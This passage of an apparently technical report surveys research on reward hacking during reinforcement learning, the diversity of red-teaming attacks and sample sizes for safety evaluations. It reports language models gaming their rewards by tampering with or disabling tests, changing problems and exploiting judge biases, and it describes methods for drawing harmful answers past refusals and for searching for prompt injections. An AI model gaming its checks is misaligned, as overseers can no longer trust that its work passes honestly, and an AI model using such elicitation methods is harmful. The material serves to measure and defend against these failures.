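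This is probably because the errors had little in common. In the largest group Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A stray symbol can earn reward from a judge on hundreds of problems, and each reward makes the same output more likely on all of them. But a bug that three particular tests miss earns reward on only one problem. Exposure should therefore be calculated separately for each mode, because a large total spread over many unrelated mistakes is less worrying than the same total from a single trick.

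### When hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking takes over a training run. They defined this as the first step at which at least half of the samples are hacks. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs. One version of the task let the policy write its own, weaker checks, and another let it pass by memorising the examples in the prompt.

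The initial hacking rate did not determine how soon a policy reached a 50% hacking rate. A policy that hacked more often before training could take longer than one that had rarely hacked. The time also varied widely for the same starting policy depending on the learning rate, prompt order and number of samples per prompt, and it differed even between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

Raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 tended to make hacking start earlier. If a policy hacks in 1% of its answers to a prompt, a group of 16 contains at least one hack 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. Developers often draw more samples to find rare correct answers, but this also makes rare exploits more likely to appear.

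Reward hacking also started earlier when easy prompts came first than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

To predict the onset, the researchers built a simulator that stores three probabilities for each prompt: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of outcomes, scores them in the manner of GRPO, and updates the probabilities. A success on one prompt can also change the probabilities on others, by amounts learned from real runs. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the median onset for the larger model under eight new recipes. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they estimated the onset from five real runs of the same recipe. (On one recipe both methods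 had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over. Without it, the simulator's average error is about 13%.)

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orderings. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orderings. The method needs earlier runs in which the policy hacked the same environment, so it helps with a known loophole that is hard to close but not with one nobody has noticed.

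### How far the two studies can be reconciled

Lyu and colleagues found that exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in 21 of the 22 exploited runs, while Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate was a poor predictor. Much of this apparent conflict arises because Lyu and colleagues compared loopholes within a run, where everything else was equal, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs with different policies and recipes. Their finding about the number of samples fits the formula, since going from 16 to 64 samples per prompt quadruples N.

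The measurements differ too. The initial hacking rate in *SimHack* includes failed attempts and tampering that accompanies correct code, so it doesn't equal the rate of wrongly rewarded answers. A rise of five percentage points marks the start of exploitation, whereas reaching 50% depends on how the behaviour then spreads across prompts.

An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect supports this reading. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a story about a forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Only the word changed between runs. The exposures in the table assume that the batch size of 128 refers to responses.

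| Share of stories with the word before training | Exposure | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 |
| 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| 7.81% | 10.0 | 11 |

With everything else fixed, more common words took over sooner, but even the rarest had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100. All these shares are multiples of 1 in 640, so the lowest may come from a single story. Several words took over from exposures far below 1.92, so 1.92 is not a general safety threshold. The learning rate was a hundred times higher than in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which may be why fewer rewards were enough for a word to take over.

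Prime Intellect also found that a secretly rewarded word spread faster when the visible task was either too hard or already solved, and more slowly when the model was still improving at it. In the maths experiments, easy problems protected against exploitation, but the rewards were different. The secret word earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so a story containing it scored higher than one without it even when both did the task perfectly. In the maths experiments, an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer, and the model produced many correct answers on easy problems.

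A policy's propensity to exploit a loophole can also change before the loophole itself earns much reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because rewarding good answers also made the feature more common. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the policy produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for hacking to start.

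Exposure is therefore most useful for ranking the loopholes in one planned run. It can't reliably show which of two recipes is safer, and a date predicted for one setting should not be applied to another.

### Fine-tuning data that teach an exploit

Developers can unintentionally make a policy more likely to exploit a loophole. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which a policy combines numbers to reach a target. The policy submits its solution and the file that tests it, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the problem, or tampering with the test. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately to see which it had done.

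They first had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write about 16,000 examples. When it couldn't find a solution, it occasionally tampered with the test. They kept the examples that passed, a common way to filter such data, and about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 were hacks. If a policy hacked at exactly that rate and every hack passed the test, 256 answers per step would give an exposure of about 3.1.

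Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on the examples before reinforcement learning. Hacking rates started near zero, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B they later peaked at 80% to 90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B hardly hacked. The same contamination evidently can affect models very differently, so 1.2% is not a threshold either.

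To isolate the effect of the share of hacks, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking generally began earlier when the share was higher. One model's hacking rate ended near 80% at every share, while another's levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the two higher ones.

Each policy also settled on one kind of exploit. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of answers under greedy decoding and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1, and practically every hack disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, hacked in about 60% of answers at both settings, always by changing the problem. Khalifa and colleagues take the 7B model's sensitivity to temperature as a sign that fine-tuning caused mode collapse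 around the exploit. The comparison is not clean, because the models differ in size and both relied on a single kind of exploit. But it shows how narrowing can concentrate a policy on a loophole, and how much a measured hacking rate can depend on the temperature.

Removing the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The policy also solved about 78% of the problems without hacking, more than with any other remedy tested.

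The reward alone would not reveal such a takeover. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which GRPO started from a policy that already hacked often. The share of answers the reward accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### The loophole audit

Before committing to a long training run, a developer can measure a policy's exposure to reward loopholes with an audit. This requires the reward, the training prompts and the exact checkpoint where reinforcement learning will start.

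1. **List the loopholes.** Start with kinds of exploit that have fooled similar rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends fuzzing, which means feeding the reward large numbers of generated wrong answers and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version. People should read some of the policy's own answers on which the two disagree, because these may reveal loopholes that nobody listed. If the reward includes a bonus for diversity, the list should cover ways to game that too.
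2. **Measure the false-positive rates.** Give each kind of exploit to the reward on several hundred training problems, with the same prompt and settings as in training. The wording should match what the policy produces. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance of one wording could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for that kind of exploit.
3. **Measure the propensities.** Draw several thousand samples from the starting checkpoint at the training temperature. A rate from another task won't do. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found that how often a model hacked in one setting did not predict how often it hacked in another, and that most models hacked more as tasks got harder.
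4. **Rank the loopholes.** Calculate N · p · f for each, separately for hard and easy prompts, along with the share q of all answers that the reward accepts. A loophole with a high exposure and f well above q needs attention first. One with f below q will probably not grow yet, but it may do so on harder prompts.
5. **Fix the worst and recalculate.** Tighten the reward or remove the exploit from the fine-tuning data, then repeat the ranking, since the policy may simply move to the next loophole. A stricter reward can also reject correct answers, so its acceptance of those needs checking as well.

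With 4,000 samples, the audit can miss rare loopholes. If an exploit never appears, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, but its exposure at 256 responses per step could still be as high as 0.19. The rarest word in the forest stories started at about that exposure. Ten times as many samples would lower the upper limit on exposure to 0.019.

The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate rare propensities with less compute by starting a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were usually too low by two to five orders of magnitude, because most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that went wrong. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but that test used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and mostly required distinguishing a model trained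 on exploits from models that were not.

The developer should repeat the audit at later checkpoints, because propensities change during training and a loophole with low initial exposure can replace the first one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe that measures how well a model has learned what its flawed reward accepts. The probe's readings rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did. Diversity measures can indicate when an extra check is worthwhile. If the reward rises while the number of distinct answers falls, someone should read the remaining answers, because both curves can look the same whether the policy has settled on a correct method or a loophole.

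## Using diversity to judge a red-teaming effort

Red-teaming can miss a harmful behaviour because the tested model shows it too rarely to appear in a few answers, or because the attacker never sends the kind of prompt that brings it out. A red team's findings therefore depend on both the distribution of the model's answers to each prompt and the distribution of the attacker's prompts.

Red teams usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of prompts) that yield a harmful output under a stated sampling budget. This rate doesn't measure how the attempts or the harmful outputs are distributed, so two red teams can report the same rate after testing very different things.

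### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A safety-trained model answers most harmful requests with some version of a refusal. If it refuses a request 99.5% of the time, a test of 16 answers will contain only refusals 92% of the time.

In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much a small sample of a model's answers misses. They took 100 harmful requests from each of four public benchmarks without changing the wording. They counted an attack as successful if any of the model's answers to the request was harmful. The table shows the success rate on AdvBench at a temperature of 1.

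| Model | 16 answers | 64 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 60% | 99% |

Llama-2-13B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B after 16 answers, but after 1,024, Llama-2-13B had given at least one harmful answer to every request. The Llama-2-7B figures rise more slowly than they would if every request carried the same risk, which is one reason to estimate risk separately for each request.

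Making the answers more varied had a similar effect to drawing more of them. With 64 answers per request from Qwen2.5-7B, a higher temperature or top-p raised the success rate on all four benchmarks. At extreme settings the answers became incoherent and the rate fell again. All these models are small and some are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Large samples also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in a thousand as harmful, 64% of requests would count as successes after 1,024 answers even if the model had refused every time. People should therefore read the flagged answers, especially when a request produced only one.

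### Searching the tail with less computation

Sampling 1,024 full answers to every request is expensive, and most of them may be refusals. Hajra and colleagues reduced the cost by discarding repetitive answers before the model had finished writing them. To end up with 16 answers of up to 512 tokens, their method works as follows:

1. Generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers.
2. Keep 256 of these openings and extend each by 64 tokens.
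3. Keep 64 and extend each by 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16 and extend each by 256 tokens.

The method takes about 94,000 tokens, compared with 524,000 for 1,024 full answers. At each selection, it favours openings to which the model assigns high probability and whose embeddings are far apart. Because it selects openings without a harmfulness judge, it can keep a kind of harmful answer that such a judge would miss.

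The 16 selected answers had an average success rate of 83% across the four models and four benchmarks, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary samples. That comparison favors the method, because the method starts from 1,024 openings. In a fairer comparison, 64 selected answers reached at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 ordinary samples in every case, and sampling took 8% to 29% as long.

The selection favours unusual answers by design, so the share of harmful ones among them is not an estimate of how often users would see harmful answers. The method also requires the model's internal representations. Hajra and colleagues suggest that outside testers could use embeddings from another model, but they have not tested this.

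Some harmful answers are too rare even for this search. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, 1,024 ordinary answers gave a success rate of 56% on AdvBench, and 64 selected answers gave 43%. After a small, well-known change to the prompts, 64 ordinary answers gave 99%. One greedy answer to each altered prompt gave 64%, so a red team that checked one answer per prompt would have underestimated its attack.

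### Retraining on varied failures

Developers often reuse the harmful answers that a red team finds as examples of what the model should avoid. Hajra and colleagues tested whether more varied examples work better. They used three methods to collect harmful answers, taking 64 answers per request from each method. They then used GRPO to train the model towards refusals and away from those answers, and drew 64 ordinary answers per request from each retrained model.

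| Source of the harmful answers | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 75% |
| Diverse beam search (an older method for varied text) | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 36% |
| Selection for diversity | 24% |

The most varied set did best, but variety may not be the whole reason. Selecting for diversity also tended to find more harmful answers than ordinary sampling, so the model may have had more to learn from. A test with equal numbers of harmful answers in each set would separate the two explanations. The comparison also measures only the rate of harmful answers, which a model can lower by refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

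Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can even make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an experiment on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. After researchers added attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's safety training, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

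### How rewarding success narrows an attacker

Many red teams now train a language model to write the attacks and reward it whenever the target gives a harmful answer. Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts for one harmful request. Eight use the same approach, and four of them succeed. The other eight use various approaches, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.375 across all 16 prompts, 0.5 for the common approach and 0.25 for the others. GRPO subtracts the overall average from each prompt's reward before rescaling, which leaves the common approach with an average of +0.125 and the others with −0.125, so training favours the common approach. The two rarer successes may have revealed more about the target, but each earns the same reward as any other success.

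In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed this narrowing when they trained an attacker and a defender against each other with GRPO, and the attacker settled on a small set of framings. They tried two remedies, both of which act on the choice of tokens rather than the choice of strategy. One kept the attacker's token entropy stable but left its dominant strategy unchanged, and the other increased variety slightly but was hard to tune.

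The narrow attacks may also have limited the defender's training. On one benchmark, training cut the share of successful attacks from 24% to about 2%. On DAN, a collection of prompts unlike those in training, the share fell only from 39% to about 25%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow attacks explain the difference, but they did not test this by training a defender against varied ones.

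In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce the narrowing and measure it over time. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was a smaller model, Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker was updated twice. Each update used 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The defender then learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked.

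After every attacker update, Tava drew eight attacks on each of 26 other requests and compared them with attacks from the untrained attacker. If d is the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request, attack diversity retention is

ADR = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

where both sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava measured success against the original defender, so changes in the defender could not affect it.

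The table gives retention and, after it, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded.

| Checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 4% | 1, 0% | 1, 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

Diversity rose early in training before it fell. In run 1, retention reached 1.41 after a single update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Someone who checked only these early updates could have concluded that training made the attacker more creative.

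Tava stopped after round 12 partly because of the budget, but by then retention had fallen clearly below 0.75 in all three runs. Retention fluctuated, and in run 1 it had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Because Tava stopped at a low point, the confidence intervals for the final values are too narrow.

The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, final retention was 0.68 to 0.72, and the intervals no longer lay wholly below 0.75. They still lay below 1, so diversity fell even after adjusting for length, but a loss of about 30% is a safer estimate than one of nearly 40%.

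Retention can be almost the same for attackers that use different mixes of strategies. By the last update, 79% of run 1's successful attacks framed the request as hypothetical or fictional. Run 3's successful attacks were spread over four kinds of approach, with no more than 32% in any of them, yet its retention was almost identical to run 1's. It is therefore useful to count strategies as well as measure retention.

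### Tracing the cause

The defender could be causing the narrowing, because each time it learns to refuse some attacks, fewer remain that work. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested this by leaving the defender untrained in one run. Another run halved the attacker's learning rate.

| Run | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
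|---|---|---|---|
| Defender trained as before | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender left untrained | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so narrowing doesn't require the defender to learn. If anything, a changing defender delayed it. An attacker that learned more slowly also seemed to narrow later, but it was less successful. With only one run per condition, the size of these effects is uncertain. The first two runs had identical settings until the defender's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point.

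Other measurements suggest that the reward reduced the attacks' diversity. At all 72 attacker updates in the original three runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack that resembled one of the previous update's successes was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a failure. A reward for success alone would push the attacker towards these groups of similar, successful attacks. By the end of the run with a trained defender, more than 80% of the attacks in each batch opened with the same four words.

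This explanation is plausible, but Tava did not change the reward to test it. Tava also used a single classifier to judge whether attacks succeeded, so the attacker may have been learning that classifier's biases as well as the defender's weaknesses.

### Distance between goals, distance between strategies

An embedding reflects what an attack asks for as well as how it asks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured the two effects with attacks on 50 harmful goals. Under one embedding model, the average cosine similarity was:

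- 0.72 for attacks with the same goal and the same strategy
- 0.65 for attacks with the same goal and different strategies
- 0.35 for attacks with different goals and the same strategy

Changing the goal lowered similarity about five times as much as changing the strategy. A red team that tried one strategy on 50 goals would therefore look far more diverse than one that tried 50 strategies on a single goal.

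Tava's measure avoids the worst of this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request, but it may still be insensitive to strategy. By the figures above, if an attacker switched from using a different strategy for every attack to using the same one for all, its mean distance would fall from 0.35 to 0.28. Its retention would be 0.81, so a threshold of 0.75 would not flag it. The other combinations of embedding model and strategy list that Song and colleagues tried give retention between 0.71 and 0.78. Tava used a different embedding model, so the comparison is rough, but retention near 0.6 suggests that the attacks became more alike in other ways besides strategy.

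Song and colleagues instead remove the part of each embedding that identifies the goal before they measure distance. This can reverse a ranking. For attacks on the same AdvBench goal, the method X-Teaming had a larger average distance than TROJail (0.27 against 0.24), but TROJail's was larger after that part was removed (0.35 against 0.21).

### Rewarding variety as well as success

If rewarding only success narrows the attacker's range, one remedy is to reward variety too, but the results so far are mixed. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for attacks whose embeddings differed from those of the untrained attacker. In one configuration, successful attacks became more varied, and the attacker succeeded more often on goals outside the training set but slightly less often on familiar ones. In another, which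 had done best without the bonus, training collapsed and hardly any attacks worked. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not try other weights for the bonus.

Song and colleagues gave separate bonuses for using neglected strategies and for varied content, but only to attacks that were already fairly effective. In tests on 30 requests, extending the bonuses to ineffective attacks increased diversity but cut success on the first attempt from 67% to 41%. A bonus of about twice the chosen weight reduced success within five attempts from 93% to 73%.

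With a moderate bonus, the attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct strategies as the strongest rival for the same number of successful attacks on three commercial models. The researchers counted these using a list of strategies that was not used in the reward. This is a sensible precaution because, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, an attacker can raise its embedding distance with irrelevant prefixes or changes in capitalisation.

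### When a high success rate covers two failure types

Suppose a model has ten known types of failure, and two red teams each make 200 attempts. Team A aims all its attempts at the two types easiest to trigger. Team B makes 20 attempts at each of the ten.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the two easiest types | 160 of 200 | 32 of 40 |
| Successes on the other eight | not tried | 28 of 160 |
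| Overall success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Failure types found | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Success rate once those two are fixed | 0% | 14% |

Both teams succeed 80% of the time on the two easiest types of failure, so Team A's overall rate is higher only because it aimed a larger share of its attacks at them. If the developer fixes those two types and Team A repeats its attacks, the model will appear safe, although at least seven types of failure remain.

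Real searches show the same trade-off. Damianakis and Psounis tested two ways of searching for prompt injections, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. One refined an attack that already worked well, and it succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques on their list. The other tried every technique in turn, and it succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios using 31 techniques. They also cite a system called ASPIRE, where a search that repeated what worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

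A coverage figure depends on the list used to calculate it. A list of techniques describes how an attack works, but a list of failure types should also record what the model did wrong, since one technique can produce both a leaked password and a deleted file. A cell with no successes may not mean that the model resists that type of attack. Padmakumar and colleagues found that some of their goals had a success rate of zero because the generated prompts had drifted away from what the detector checked for. Team B's 20 failed attempts on the tenth type are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

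### What to report

The success rate should come with the number of attempts per goal, the number of answers per attempt, the sampling settings and the judge. Separate rates for each failure type are more useful than the average. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* also recommends reporting severity, how many apparent failures experts reject, and how often a failure recurs in new trials.

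That 2025 paper also scores how much each failure differs from publicly known attacks, which helps identify a red team that only repeats known attacks.

To show coverage, a red-teaming report should list the failure types the team found, those it tried to elicit but couldn't, and those it never tried. An automated classifier can label most of the failures by type, but people should check a sample of the labels and read the failures that fit no category.

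If the team trained its attacker, it should report the attacker's diversity retention relative to the untrained version, with and without matching for length. A human red team can use its first batch of attempts as the baseline. If retention has fallen, adding attacks from earlier checkpoints may restore some of the variety. In Tava's run 1, the round 4 attacker already succeeded on the first attempt for 42% of requests, and its attacks were still as spread out as before training.

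A red-teaming effort reaches diminishing returns when further successful attacks reveal few new types of failure. To see how quickly new types are still appearing, evaluators can plot the number of distinct types against the number of successful attacks, averaged over many random orderings of the attacks. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next success will reveal a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of successes. With three such types among 60 successes, the chance is about 5%.

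The choice of categories affects where the curve flattens. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a red-teaming system for AI agents that covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 attack strategies within 500 successful attacks. The number of combinations of risk and strategy it had covered was still growing after that.

A flat curve can also mean that the attacker can't find the model's remaining failures. In the prompt injection tests, the search that refined one good attack found all 20 of its techniques in the first 100 attempts and none in the next 429. The broader search had found 24 by attempt 100 and eventually found 31. A red team should therefore try a different attacker before stopping, or restrict the current one to techniques it has neglected. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only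 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

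## Deciding how many samples a safety evaluation needs

A safety evaluation often tries to estimate how frequently a model gives harmful answers to a particular kind of prompt, whereas a red team looks for any harmful behaviour it can find. Suppose a developer can generate and judge 1,000 answers. They could send 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. The better choice depends on how much the risk differs between prompts and how much answers to the same prompt vary.

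Researchers usually publish evaluations without deciding how many samples they need. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues examined 67 benchmark papers from COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025 and found that over 90% of them based their scores on a single answer to each prompt, or only the best one. The review covered all kinds of benchmarks, so the share among safety benchmarks may differ.

### Splitting the variance

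Per-prompt risk is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. Let μ be its average over all the prompts of interest and σ² its variance between prompts. If a developer draws n prompts and k answers to each, the measured harm rate has a variance of

σ²/n + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk)

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derives this formula for correct answers, but it works equally well for harmful ones. The first term comes from the choice of prompts, and sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't reduce it. The second comes from randomness in the answers and shrinks with more prompts or more answers per prompt. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate.

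An evaluation might sample ten answers to each of 100 prompts and have a harm rate of 5%. If all answers to a given prompt get the same verdict, 5% of prompts have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, the second term is zero, and the standard error is √(0.0475/100), about 2.2 percentage points. Sampling one answer per prompt would give the same standard error. If instead every prompt has the same 5% risk, σ² is zero and the standard error is √(0.0475/1,000), about 0.7 points.

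Real policies fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ²/(μ − μ²), is the correlation between the verdicts on two answers to the same prompt. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a harm rate of 5%.

| ρ | 100 prompts, 1 answer each | 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
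| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

When a policy has collapsed onto one answer per prompt, ρ is close to 1, so a developer needs more prompts to get a more precise estimate. When the policy is more varied, sampling more answers to the same prompts also improves precision, although sampling the same number of answers from new prompts improves it at least as much.

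A diversity score can't replace a measurement of ρ, because the variation that matters here is in the verdict. Sixteen refusals that each give a different reason may have a high Vendi score, but they all count as harmless.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger population. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on all similar questions. For a fixed list, the first term disappears. If answers to the same prompt always get the same verdict, one answer per prompt then gives the exact harm rate, but only for those 100 prompts.

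### How much repetition can help

There are few published measurements of ρ for harmful answers, but Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured it for code in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. In about 80% of model-problem pairs, the model passed all five runs or failed all five. ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. Compared with one run per problem, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most.

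Treating the five runs as independent produced intervals that were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed list. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

A higher temperature would probably lower ρ, and ρ may differ between harmful requests and programming problems, so it is worth measuring in a small pilot before running many repetitions.

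### Prompts that come from the same source

Safety test sets often contain many versions of one request, which may give less information than the same number of unrelated requests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on maths problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval, which treats problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

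If each source supplies m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ within the source, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is called the design effect. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so using ten versions of each template gave a factor of about 7.7, and 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The measured increase was larger, mainly because the comparison sample included a large share of a small pool of templates. The correlation within a source can also be low. It was only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same code repository, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

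A developer comparing two checkpoints should give both the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends using the difference between the two models' scores on each question, because this removes the variation from questions that are easier or harder for both models. Suppose one checkpoint always answers 5 of 100 prompts harmfully, and a later one always does so on the same five and three more. The harmful response rate rises by three points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points if we treat the two tests as unrelated, but about 1.7 if we compare them prompt by prompt.

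### When a test finds nothing

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still have a harmful-answer rate above zero. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance that n independent samples are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If none of 300 samples is harmful, the upper limit is about 1%, and if none of 3,000 is harmful, it is about 0.1%. A single harmful answer among 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

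The upper limit applies to a single prompt's risk if the developer sampled 300 answers to that prompt, and to the average risk over the population of prompts if the developer sampled one answer to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts. If the developer sampled ten answers to each of 30 prompts, it is safest to assume that ρ equals 1. The test then amounts to only 30 independent samples, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

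*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) used independent trials of this kind to compare four models on about 225 safety prompts. Some models with similar scores after three answers per prompt had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two after 20 to 100 answers. Most estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers.

Broadwater also reports that failure rates rose as the number of samples grew, which is odd. With independent samples, the expected share of answers that fail is the same after three answers as after 100, and only the share of prompts with at least one failure should rise. Fifty samples are enough to detect only fairly common failures, since even when all 50 are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate.

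### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how consistently four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 876 prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A language model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

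Some of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged these two labels, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen examined only one model by topic, and its responses were by far the least consistent on requests for copyrighted text and the most consistent on requests about self-harm. An average ρ can therefore hide large differences between topics.

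The next table shows the share of prompts with mixed labels among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and at least five at higher ones. These numbers are based on how often the label from a small sample matches the majority label from a larger one. This is a reasonable way to classify prompts but a poor way to find harm, because the majority label can hide a serious risk. If a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, about 94% of five-answer samples will have a non-compliant majority.

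### Changes under greedy decoding

Some verdicts vary even at temperature zero, because rounding differences can change greedy answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeated greedy runs of the same models on the same prompts. Only 12% to 58% of the answers matched character for character, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. They attribute this to how the software grouped prompts into batches. Changes to and from refusal largely cancelled out, so the overall refusal rate was more stable than the verdicts on individual prompts.

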